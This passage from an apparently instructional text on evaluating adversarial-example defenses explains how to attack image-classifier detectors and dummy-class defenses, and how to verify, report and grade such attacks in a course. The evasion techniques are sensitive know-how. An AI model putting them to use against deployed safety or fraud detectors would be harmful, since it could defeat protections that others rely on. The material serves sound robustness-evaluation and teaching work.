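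Neither paper claims white-box robustness, and neither defense could provide it. Both preserve the predicted label, so any image that fools the bare network also fools the defended one. An attacker with the weights can ignore the modified scores and run PGD on the bare network. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their defense has no effect on label-only attacks, and the same reasoning applies to any defense that changes only the scores.

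The claims are fair for a narrower case, in which a service returns scores, hides its model, and enforces a query limit, and the attacker lacks a good substitute model. For Dashed Line Defense, τ and h must also stay secret, although its paper publishes their default values. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and query the model, and shouldn't limit computing power artificially. A query limit is less artificial when a company counts and charges for requests, but the company has to enforce it, even against attackers with several accounts.

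This protection also distorts the probabilities that the service's users receive. Javeri and colleagues set a limit of 0.5 on the total change to the probabilities, but the average change they measured on ImageNet was 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. A service whose customers don't need accurate probabilities could return only the label, which stops score-based attacks completely.

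## Attacking defenses that detect or redirect adversarial inputs

BPDA and EOT give PGD a usable gradient, but PGD still fails if it optimizes the wrong objective. Ordinary PGD only increases the classifier's loss, so against a detector, more steps and restarts may just produce more images that the detector rejects.

A successful attack on a detector must keep every pixel within ε of the original, make the classifier choose a wrong label, and make the detector accept the image. PGD enforces the pixel limit by clipping, but no similar operation finds the nearest image that a network mislabels or a detector accepts. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that however the attacker arranges the problem, there is at least one condition that standard gradient descent can't enforce directly.

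### A weighted sum of two losses

The most common solution is to maximize a single number that combines both goals:

L(f(x′), y) − λ · D(x′)

Here L is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, D is the detector's suspicion score for the altered image x′, and λ sets how much the detector counts. This changes only one line of PGD, but the attacker has to find a suitable λ. As a made-up example, suppose a detector rejects images that score above 0.5, and PGD can reach three altered versions of a picture.

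| Image | Classifier's loss | Detector's score | Result | Total, λ = 5 | Total, λ = 13 | Total, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | Wrong label, rejected | 5.5 | −1.7 | −8.0 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | Wrong label, accepted | 1.5 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | Correct label, accepted | −0.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 |

Only B fools the whole defense, but the attack selects A when λ is 5 and C when λ is 20. B has the highest total only when λ is between about 11.7 and 14.5. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses up the allowed change on a goal it has already met. They add that λ has to suit both the beginning and the end of the attack, and that in the worst case no single value suits both.

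Students can search for λ separately for each image, raising it when the detector rejects the result and lowering it when the label stays correct. They can also cap both terms. If raising the loss above 3 or lowering the detector score below 0.3 adds nothing to the total, B has the highest total for every positive λ.

Kernel density estimation detects adversarial examples by checking whether an image's internal features are typical of its class. Carlini and Wagner attacked it in 2017 by adding a term to the attack's loss that dropped to zero once an image looked more typical than half of the training images. They first made an ordinary adversarial example and then modified it until the detector accepted it, so that each phase could use its own weight. The attack worked on MNIST, but it raised the average ℓ2 length of the change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing.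 On CIFAR-10 the attack was unnecessary because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already looked more typical than the original images.

### Treating "detected" as an extra class

Carlini and Wagner's best-known construction has no λ for the detector. It merges the classifier and the detector into one classifier, G, with an additional class for rejected images. If the classifier has N classes with logits Z_F(x)ᵢ, and the detector's raw score Z_D(x) is positive when it rejects an image, then:

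- G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes, i ≤ N
- G(x)ᵢ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class, i = N + 1

Suppose the logits for dog, car and ship are 6, 9 and 1, and the detector's score is 0.5. The extra class scores 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, so G outputs "detected". If the attack lowers the detector's score to −0.2, the extra class falls to 7.2 and G outputs "car". The attacker can therefore run an ordinary targeted attack on G with "car" as the target. An untargeted attack would be a mistake because it would count "detected" as a wrong label.

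The formula makes G mostly linear in the logits because gradient attacks work badly when part of the loss varies by several orders of magnitude. On MNIST, the attack succeeded every time against a detector by Gong and others, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network.

The formula works only if the highest logit is positive, which students should check. If the highest logit is −2 and the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class scores −3, and G accepts an image that the detector rejects. Adding the same constant to every logit fixes this without changing the classifier's probabilities.

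The construction failed against a detector by Feinman and others that runs the network many times with dropout and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. The detector caught 60% of the altered images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the variation score. The detector computes this score from probabilities instead of logits, so its size changes too much for the attack to balance. They replaced G with the average of the usual attack loss over several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of dropped units. An image that all the copies label "car" will also get consistent answers in the detector's runs. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, although on CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as on the undefended network.

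Sometimes the attacker can limit the search to inputs that pass the detector's test. One detector in the same study checked for unusual values along directions in which ordinary MNIST images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner let the attack change images only along the other directions, and the detector no longer caught the adversarial images.

### Switching between the two goals

Another way to avoid choosing λ is to check the classifier's label before every step. The attack raises the classifier's loss if the label is still correct and lowers the detector's score if it is already wrong. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) describes this method, which Bryniarski and colleagues call selective gradient descent. The image tends to move back and forth across the decision boundary, so the program should save any image that meets all three conditions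 instead of returning the last one.

Plain switching works badly when the two gradients point in nearly opposite ways, because each step undoes the one before. The remedy is to remove from each step the part that affects the other goal. If g_c is the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_d is the gradient of the detector's score, a step that changes the label without making the image more suspicious is:

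g_c − ((g_c · g_d) / (g_d · g_d)) · g_d

For an image with two pixels, let the classifier's gradient be g_c = (3, −1) and the detector's gradient be g_d = (2, 1). Both g_c · g_d and g_d · g_d equal 5, so removing the component of g_c along g_d gives the step g_c − g_d = (1, −2). The dot product of this step with g_d is zero, so a small move in this direction leaves the detector's score almost unchanged.

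Students can easily lose this property in code. The formula in Carlini's paper divides by the product of the two gradients' lengths, which is correct only if the lengths are equal. In this example it gives about (1.59, −1.71), which still raises the detector's score. Taking the sign of each entry, as PGD normally does, turns (1, −2) into (1, −1), which also raises it. Students can instead step along the projected gradient without taking signs, and check that its dot product with the detector's gradient is close to zero. Clipping can still change the direction when pixels reach the edge of the allowed range.

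### The honeypot session

In a 2020 screen recording, Carlini broke the honeypot defense from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019), which plants a deliberate weakness in the network for each class. The defense adds a faint pattern of five small squares to some training images and labels them all with one class, so the network learns to associate the pattern with that class. An attacker who follows the gradient toward that class tends to find this shortcut.

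The defenders record the average activations that the pattern produces just before the final softmax, and reject any image whose activations are too similar to this signature. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, Shan and colleagues reported detecting at least 94% of the adversarial examples from six standard attacks.

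Carlini measured his progress with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on a threshold. The AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random ordinary one. If two adversarial images score 0.3 and 0.9 and two ordinary ones score 0.2 and 0.5, the adversarial image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Shan and colleagues had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, which was allowed a change 6.3 times as large.

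Carlini spent about the first 20 minutes setting up his tools. At 26 minutes he began writing a baseline attack, plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with nothing in it to evade the detector. At 44 minutes his results matched the paper's. He had used almost a third of the session without weakening the defense, but he now knew that his copy of the model and his attack code worked.

At 59 minutes he began strengthening the attack by tuning parameters and slightly changing the loss. At 72 minutes the AUC was 0.40, already worse for the defender than random guessing. Before going on, he tested his images on a clean copy of the defense's code to rule out a mistake in his own setup.

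Carlini's first successful attack optimized a weighted sum of the misclassification loss and the similarity to the signature. He set the weight λ to 8 by hand, after finding that 5 was too small and 10 too large. He reports an AUC of 0.46 for this attack. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and failed, and he could not explain why. A defense paper that reports a failed attack with a sensible loss may therefore still have used the wrong settings.

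At 74 minutes he split the loss into two modes, depending on whether the image was already mislabeled. By 116 minutes the AUC had fallen to 0.25. From 125 minutes he adjusted more parameters, tried several ideas that didn't help, and decided to run the attack for longer. The final AUC, at 142 minutes, was 0.017, so the detector scored adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones in about 98% of pairs. The paper's version of the final attack also uses orthogonal steps. With the threshold set to reject 10% of ordinary images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones.

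Stopping at 72 minutes would have left open how many adversarial images the detector still catches. An AUC of 0.40 is possible even if it catches 40% of them with no false alarms, provided the other 60% all look less suspicious than any ordinary image. Students should therefore also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, for which Carlini and Wagner recommend 1%.

Keeping the signature secret would not have protected this version of the defense. The defense works because ordinary adversarial examples resemble the signature, so an attacker can generate a batch of them and use their average activations to estimate it. Carlini reported that the same attack also broke the defense when it used this estimate.

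### What happened to the repaired version

Shan and colleagues described Carlini's attacks in the final version of their paper and acknowledged that the attacks broke the basic defense. They proposed comparing only a random subset of neurons and planting several weaknesses per class. Bryniarski and colleagues, including Carlini, then attacked a version that used random neurons, along with three other detectors.

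An attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the image the attacker's randomly selected wrong label and the detector accepted the image. The table shows the success rates at ε = 0.01 with the detector's threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

| Detector | What it examines | Original evaluation | Switching | Switching with orthogonal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots with random neurons | Similarity to a planted signature | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
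| Dense Layer Analysis | Activations inside the network | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis detector | Differences between neighboring pixels | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

At ε = 0.031, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. But at the smaller bound, orthogonal steps succeeded less than half as often as plain switching against Dense Layer Analysis. The two versions differ by a few lines of code, so students should try both. The researchers warn against applying their method to a new defense without understanding why it works.

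The last row is weaker evidence than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues didn't reproduce the original system exactly. They rewrote the detector in PyTorch and replaced its classifier with a small neural network to test whether the pixel statistics could reliably reveal adversarial examples. For the honeypots and Dense Layer Analysis, they used the defenders' trained models and sent their altered images to the defenders, who confirmed the results.

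### Matching a clean image in "The Odds are Odd"

An attacker can also choose an ordinary image of another class and alter the original until the network's internal values match those of the chosen image. A detector that uses only those values then can't distinguish the altered image from the ordinary one. Tramèr and colleagues used this approach against "The Odds are Odd", a detector by Roth and others that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the logits change.

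The detector starts with the predicted class's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of another class. It measures the lead on the image as given, then the average lead over many noisy copies. If the lead drops too much against any other class, it rejects the image. These made-up numbers show why standard attacks fail when the limit is a drop of 3:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Drop | Result |
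|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7 | 1 | Accepted |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 20 | Rejected |
| PGD with EOT | 60 | 45 | 15 | Rejected |
| Attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 | Rejected |

PGD makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, so that label's lead over the others can drop sharply when noise is added. Adding EOT makes the wrong label more robust to noise, but the confidence remains abnormal. An attack that minimizes the change to the image stops just past the point where the label flips, so noise easily flips it back. Roth et al. tested an adaptive attack, PGD with EOT, but its objective still produced images that the detector was built to catch.

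Tramèr and colleagues needed an image with an ordinary lead that also resists noise as well as an ordinary image does. They proceeded in two stages on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

1. For each image x, they picked an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimize ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², the squared distance between the two lists of logits. This gives x′ the lead of an ordinary image. The classifier was wrong every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images, where the original paper claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.
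2. They averaged the same distance over random noise added to x′, which is EOT applied to the new objective. The classifier was still wrong every time, and the detector caught none.

A version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise instead of one looks stricter, but it caught only 10% of the images from the first stage. Each of the ten tests can raise a false alarm, so the defender has to make every test more lenient to keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed.

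Logit matching works less well on robust classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, on an adversarially trained network, an attacker can seldom make an image's logits match those of a different class within the bound. They expect their attack to fail if someone builds this detector on such a network, and they leave the combination as an exercise. As one option, they suggest including the noise-free lead more directly in the loss. The exercise would suit a student who has already reproduced the published attack.

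### Defenses with dummy classes

A defense can also make an attack's standard objective useless without rejecting any inputs. In the dummy-class defense by Wang and others, a classifier for K classes produces 2K scores, one for each real class and one for each class's dummy partner. A CIFAR-10 network, for example, has outputs for both "dog" and "dummy dog". During training, the network learns to assign clean dogs to "dog" and adversarial dogs to "dummy dog". At test time, either output counts as "dog".

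Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* why standard attacks fail against defenses that use dummy labels. These attacks aim to lower the correct label's score below that of any other label. Suppose an altered dog picture scores 2 for "dog", 5 for "dummy dog" and 4 for "car". The attack has met its goal because 2 is less than 5, but the model still outputs "dog" because it counts "dummy dog" as "dog". An attack actually succeeds only when the higher of the two dog scores is below the highest score outside the pair. In this example it is 1 point above, so the attack has failed.

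DAWA lowers both dog scores at once. Its loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy losses, one for "dog" and one for "dummy dog", with weights α and 1 − α, where

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (z_dog − z_dummy)))

The constant c controls how sharply the weight shifts toward the higher score. With c = 2, close to the best value on one of the models, the scores above give α ≈ 0.002, so the attack concentrates almost entirely on "dummy dog". Nearly equal scores get nearly equal weights. Yu and colleagues found that a very large c, which makes the weight switch abruptly between the two, weakened the attack. They also divide the logits by the gap between the two highest, which prevents the rounding errors that made defensive distillation look robust.

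The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for models trained with three kinds of adversarial training plus dummy classes. The longer version of DAWA also targets specific wrong classes.

| Images and training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 88.81% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
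| CIFAR-10, consistency training | 89.51% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 70.71% | 25.20% | 16.56% | 10.55% |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 56.73% | 27.44% | 20.92% | 17.33% |
| CIFAR-100, consistency training | 72.29% | 25.66% | 19.16% | 14.21% |

A chart in the same paper gives figures for the first model that differ by about two to four points, so the decimals aren't very reliable, but the drop is far larger than that discrepancy. The models remain more robust than an undefended network, which would score near zero. The first model seems less robust than plain adversarial training, which kept 47% accuracy on a different network in the 2018 re-test. Its high clean accuracy probably reflects the usual tradeoff with robustness.

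A simpler attack is worth trying before DAWA. The student can replace each pair of scores with the higher of the two, which turns the defense into an ordinary ten-class network, and then run PGD with a logit loss. Yu and colleagues argue that attacking the combined output as a single unit isn't enough, but they don't report a separate result for this attack. Comparing the two attacks on the same model would make a good short project.

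### Habits that keep an attack simple

Merging the pairs of scores follows advice that Tramèr and colleagues drew from their thirteen attacks. They start with plain gradient descent on a suitable loss and add complexity only when that fails, because a simple attack's failures are easier to diagnose.

They also advise attacking the whole defense, or something close to it, whenever it is differentiable from end to end. For example, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study examines a defense that blurs each image by averaging every 3 × 3 block of pixels. Blurring corrected the label on 80% of the adversarial examples that barely fooled the original network. But a blur is one more layer, and when Carlini and Wagner attacked it together with the network, they needed no larger changes to the images than without the defense.

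Some parts of a defense do nothing except make it harder to attack. The defense based on error-correcting codes ended with log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. In 32-bit arithmetic, exp(100) is too large to store, so the program can't compute a useful gradient through this step. Removing it broke the defense. With a more complicated defense, a student can print the size of each component's contribution for a few images and look for one that decides the label. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues doubted that the four terms in the generative classifier's score for each class all mattered equally, and they considered attacking only one.

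The attacker can leave components of the defense out of the model used to compute the gradient, simplifying it as much as the attack allows, but the final images have to fool the complete defense.

The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always indicates a stronger attack. Students can test a proposed loss on paper by asking whether the attack would succeed if the optimizer found its maximum. The standard loss fails this test against the dummy-class defense, because the network may classify the image that maximizes it as "dummy dog". A plain weighted sum fails for most values of λ, as images A and C showed. The capped version passes if the caps lie beyond the points where the label changes and the detector accepts the image, because an image that reaches both caps then fools both the classifier and the detector.

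## Verifying, reporting and grading the result

A break is believable when someone who distrusts the attack code can confirm the result without running it. Students therefore save the altered images to a file, and a separate script feeds them to the defense and counts the errors. Instructors can write this script once and hand it out at the start of the assignment.

### Checking the saved images

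The script should share no code with the attack, because a mistake in shared code would distort both. It needs five steps:

1. Load the original images and labels from the standard test set, not from the student's files, and match each altered image to its original.
2. Confirm that every pixel is within ε of the original and between 0 and 1, with a tolerance of about one millionth for rounding errors.
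3. Load the defense in a fresh process, from an untouched copy of the paper's code and weights.
4. Classify the original images and compare the result with the paper's clean accuracy.
5. Classify the altered images and record, for each one, whether the label is correct.

The second step would have exposed the error in the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, where each stage measured the bound from the previous stage's output. Checking that all differences are at most ε is safer than searching for differences greater than ε. If a bug fills an image with "not a number" values, both comparisons are false, so the check rejects the image but the search finds no violation. The program may then count the network's meaningless output as a misclassification.

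File formats can also push an image over the bound. Ordinary image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding to these levels is harmless at ε = 8/255, because a value within eight levels of the original stays within eight levels. But the robustness claim for the ensemble diversity defense is at ε = 0.01, which is 2.55 levels. Rounding turns a change of 2.55 levels into 3, so the saved image exceeds the bound by 18%. Students avoid the problem by saving the pixel values as decimals. Whatever the format, they should test the saved file rather than the copy in memory, because an adversarial image that barely crosses the decision boundary may no longer fool the model after rounding.

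The script measures accuracy on a fresh copy of the defense because attack code often changes the model. A student may have swapped in a smooth approximation for the backward pass, or replaced a voting rule with a mean, and forgotten to undo the change. For a deterministic defense, the script can also classify the images one at a time and then in batches of 100. If any label changes, the model is probably still in training mode.

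Students should use the paper's own test images if it identifies them, and otherwise fix a random sample before the first attack. Choosing the sample afterward makes it easy to keep only the images on which the attack worked. They also need to check which images the paper's percentages are based on. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers, but not all, count an adversarial example only if the model labeled the original correctly. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 540 of those, the attack's success rate is 60% of the 900, and robust accuracy is 36% of the 1,000. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 40%, which is the model's accuracy under attack on only the 900 images.

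Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a new attack on a defense already known to be broken, or on one built to be weak. A student attacking a randomized defense could test the attack on an ordinary network with faint noise added to its input, where it should bring accuracy close to zero. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the real defense's randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, the fault is probably in the attack, and the student should repair it before turning the randomness back on.

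The defense's authors are the best people to find a mistake in a break. For their 2020 study, Tramèr and colleagues offered each defense's authors code or adversarial images, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked. The saved images are the most useful thing to send, since the authors can run them through their own copy of the defense in minutes. In a course, I would have the instructor check the result first and send a single message for the whole class. A break of a simplified rewrite isn't worth sending, because it doesn't test the authors' code.

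### Scoring by the worst case for each image

Results from different attacks combine in the same way as restarts of PGD. Suppose attack A fools the model on images 1 to 5 out of ten, and attack B fools it on images 4 to 8. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy. Together they fool the model on images 1 to 8, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. As a formula,

robust accuracy ≤ (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

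where n is the number of images and c(i, a) is 1 if the model labels image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The program takes the minimum over attacks for each image first, then averages over images. Averaging first and then reporting the lowest accuracy gives 50% in this example.

Carlini and colleagues say that the two figures are often very close in practice, as one would expect when the strongest attack succeeds on nearly every image that the others succeed on. They still prefer the per-image figure, partly because it prevents uninformative comparisons in which one defense does better against attack X and another against attack Y. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports such a figure over five cases: the unaltered image, FGSM, PGD with 20 steps, PGD with 100 steps, and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. Including the unaltered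 image is good practice, because an attack can accidentally correct a misclassification. But three of the four attacks are closely related, so the combination is less varied than it looks. The paper also gives a separate AutoAttack figure.

Combining attacks also increases the false alarms that randomized defenses cause. Suppose a model mislabels any image 5% of the time by chance. If a student counts the model as fooled on an image when any of 20 attacks succeeds, its measured accuracy would be only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%, even if the attacks have no effect. The student should instead use the attacks to choose one altered version of each image, then classify that version again with fresh random draws and count only the new answers.

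### How many images are enough

Accuracy measured on part of a dataset is only an estimate of the accuracy on all of it. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of images. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 1.6 with 1,000. The true figure lies within two standard errors of the estimate about 95% of the time.

RobustBench's introductory code example loads 50 CIFAR-10 images, which is enough to show that the program works but gives a standard error of 7 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests its models on a fixed quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four parts. Its figures are about 0.5 points higher than the public leaderboard's. That gap is within sampling error, since the standard error is about 0.9 points for 2,500 images and an accuracy near 70%. The paper can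 still compare its models with each other because it tests them all on the same images, but its figures aren't directly comparable with those from the full test set.

Comparing two attacks on the same images is more precise than comparing them on different samples. Suppose that, on 1,000 images, a new attack succeeds on 40 where an old attack failed and fails on 10 where the old one succeeded. The new attack leads by 3 points, with a standard error of about √(40 + 10) ≈ 7 images, or 0.7 points. If the student had run the attacks on two different samples of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.2 points, and the lead could easily have been chance.

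Sampling error accounts only for the choice of images, not for the possibility that a better attack exists, which is usually the larger uncertainty. A published robust accuracy of "48.4% ± 0.5" can be wrong by 48 points, as happened with the ensemble diversity defense.

### AutoAttack as a second opinion

Croce and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images for which the earlier ones failed to fool the model. The result is therefore already the worst case over the four attacks for each image.

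- The first attack is APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The second is APGD with a loss called the difference of logits ratio. This divides the margin between the correct label and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation don't affect it.
- The third, a targeted version of the FAB attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.
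- The last is Square Attack, the only one of the four that needs no gradients.

AutoAttack is a good check on the student's own attack because the student didn't write it and it has no settings to tune. If AutoAttack leaves lower accuracy than the student's attack, the student's attack has a bug, a poor loss or too few steps. If it leaves higher accuracy, the student's knowledge of the defense has probably helped. Either way, the final accuracy should combine both results, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks.

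AutoAttack is unreliable for some kinds of defense. Croce and colleagues exclude three of them from RobustBench: models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimization loop for each image. A model outside these three groups can still use a mechanism that AutoAttack wasn't designed for, as the dummy-class defense did. AutoAttack also doesn't try to fool a separate detector.

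AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved, which is three or more images out of 1,000. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a k-Winners-Take-All network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. Students who see the warning should treat it like any other sign of gradient masking and re-examine the gradients.

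### What the leaderboard shows now

As of April 2026, an adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and others ranks first among 98 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. The next two models have 73.10% and 71.59% robust accuracy. The version of adversarial training that Mądry and others published in 2018 ranks 79th with 44.04%, and an ordinary network scores 0%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, published in June 2026, still lists the Bartoldson network first.

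The second-place model on RobustBench has a higher AutoAttack score (75.28%) than the leader, but RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The second-place model is the Bartoldson network with an added component called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their mean. When attackers used APGD with BPDA to get past MeanSparse, the model's accuracy fell to 73.10%.

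The same thing happened with every such addition in the table below. The last three columns show robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for that dataset.

| Addition and dataset | Network without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the Bartoldson network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a network by Peng and others, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
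| MeanSparse on a network by Wang and others, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE layer on a network by Rebuffi and others, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, each addition appears to make the network more robust, by one to nearly five points. Under the best known attack, each network does slightly worse with the addition than without it. The leaderboard marks the neural ODE and k-Winners-Take-All results as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse ones, so a result without that mark may still be unreliable. A plug-in component on top of an adversarially trained network is a promising target for a student, and the first thing to compute is the accuracy of that network alone. An attack that needs little compute is often enough. For the neural ODE model, the lowest accuracy came from testing it on adversarial images made on the underlying network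 as well as AutoAttack's own.

Even researchers can read the wrong column, as Bunzel (2026) does in *VanillaBench* by naming the MeanSparse model the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. Carlini and colleagues' rule for citing earlier defenses is to use the accuracy under the strongest known attack, not the accuracy claimed in the original paper.

Bunzel focuses on the clean accuracy of an undefended network of the same design, which most defense papers leave out. Across 96 of the CIFAR-10 models, the robust ones had clean accuracy 7.6 points lower on average, though for more than half of them he had to compare against a closely related design. Students who conclude that a defense is probably sound should include this loss of accuracy in their write-up.

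### Reporting an attack that failed

Students who can't lower a defense's accuracy should list what they tried, in order, and why they tried it. The made-up log below is for an adversarially trained network with a published robust accuracy of 47.0%, attacked on 1,000 images.

| Attempt | Reason for trying it | Accuracy left by this attack | Accuracy left by all so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's PGD, 20 steps | Reproduce the claim | 47.1% | 47.1% |
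| PGD, 200 steps, five restarts | The loss was still rising at step 20 | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| The same with a logit loss | Cross-entropy may have been the wrong objective | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Images made on a similar network | Gradients might be masked | 63.0% | 44.3% |
| AutoAttack | Second opinion | 44.2% | 44.0% |

The last column falls quickly at first and then hardly changes, and this pattern is more informative than any single row. Each row also needs the step size, number of restarts and loss function, along with how the student chose them. Carlini and colleagues recommend a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks over a huge table of similar ones.

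The report should then list which diagnostics the attack passed, such as convergence, nonzero gradients, and success when ε is unlimited. It should also give the result of running the attack on a deliberately weak model, because a failed attack is informative only if it would have succeeded on a broken defense. Random search deserves little weight. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

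From the log above, the student may conclude that this model's robust accuracy on these images at 8/255 is at most 44.0%, and that the published figure was about three points too high. The student may also say how likely a large further drop seems, and give reasons. For example, the gradients look healthy, several different attacks give similar results, and the method is plain adversarial training, which many specialists have attacked. In the 2021 RobustBench paper, the best and second-best attacks on the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and others differed by only 0.03 points. A student who gets within a point of the best known result on that network has completed the task.

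Only a proof can set a lower limit on robust accuracy. One small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard comes with a proof that at least 32.24% of the test images are safe at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures, so no future attack can lower the measured result by more than 0.4 points. The network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, though. Larger and more accurate networks have no bound this tight, so for them the student can report only an upper limit and an opinion about how close it is to the true figure.

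A report on a successful attack should specify the exact code version, weights and threat model that the result applies to, and compare the final accuracy with that of the same network without the defense. The student can usually claim that the original evaluation was inadequate, but not that the idea behind the defense is worthless.

### A proposed grading scheme

The following scheme is a proposal. None of the eleven courses described earlier uses it, and nobody has tested it on a class. It uses the prepared list of targets, which includes at least one defense that is probably sound.

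| Part of the work | Marks | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the claim | 10 | The dataset, bound, attacker's knowledge and model, and the lowest accuracy the paper reports |
| Reproducing it | 15 | Matching clean and robust accuracy, or a careful account of the gap |
| Submitted images | 25 | Accuracy of an untouched copy of the defense, scored automatically |
| Diagnosis | 25 | Hypotheses about the original evaluation, and experiments that could have refuted them |
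| Explanation | 15 | Why the attack worked or failed, and what follows about the defense |
| Reproducibility | 10 | A script that runs on the staff's machine, with every setting recorded |

The automatic score needs a reference accuracy, which staff compute in advance by combining AutoAttack, their own best attack and any published break, image by image. A student gets all 25 marks if their attack leaves the model's accuracy no more than two points above the reference, and loses one mark for each further point. The two-point margin allows for random starts and the staff's greater experience. An image that violates the bound counts as correctly labeled, so a single bad image has little effect on the mark. Students need the checking script from the first day, because otherwise a tiny rounding error in every image could lose them all 25 marks.

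One student might attack the ensemble diversity defense, which has a published accuracy of 48.4% and a reference accuracy of 0%, and reduce its accuracy to 7%. Another might attack an adversarially trained network with a published accuracy of 47% and a reference accuracy of 44%, and reduce its accuracy to 45.5%. Under the proposed rule, the first student gets 20 marks and the second gets 25. Grading by the drop from the published accuracy would instead give the first student nearly full marks and the second almost none.

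The rule can be too generous. The second student could have run only the paper's own attack, stopped at 47%, and received 24 marks, while the first would have received none for the same effort. Assigning every student two defenses, without saying how many on the list are sound, would make grades depend less on luck. The marks for diagnosis also help, because a student who runs only the paper's attack has no evidence that the remaining accuracy is real.

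For a sound defense, a strong diagnosis tests a specific suspicion, such as that the attack stopped too early, and shows with one controlled change that it doesn't explain the remaining accuracy. For a broken defense, it identifies the step in the original evaluation that failed. Students who call a defense sound when the reference accuracy is near zero lose most of the diagnosis marks as well as the automatic ones. The grading script also withholds the automatic marks if a claimed break uses perturbations larger than ε.

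Some students will beat the reference. Staff should check their images, give them full marks, and use the new figure the following year, but they shouldn't lower the reference for classmates who have already submitted. The assignment doesn't need hidden test images, unlike a contest to train the most accurate classifier. An adversarial image is valid evidence however long the student spent on it, because the claim being tested is that no allowed change to the image will change its label.

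Diagnosis and explanation take the longest to grade. Staff can supplement the grading with a five-minute conversation about the student's log of attempts, which becomes more important if a coding agent may have written the account. They can ask why the student made one attempt before another, or what result they expected from it before running it.

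## What AI coding agents change

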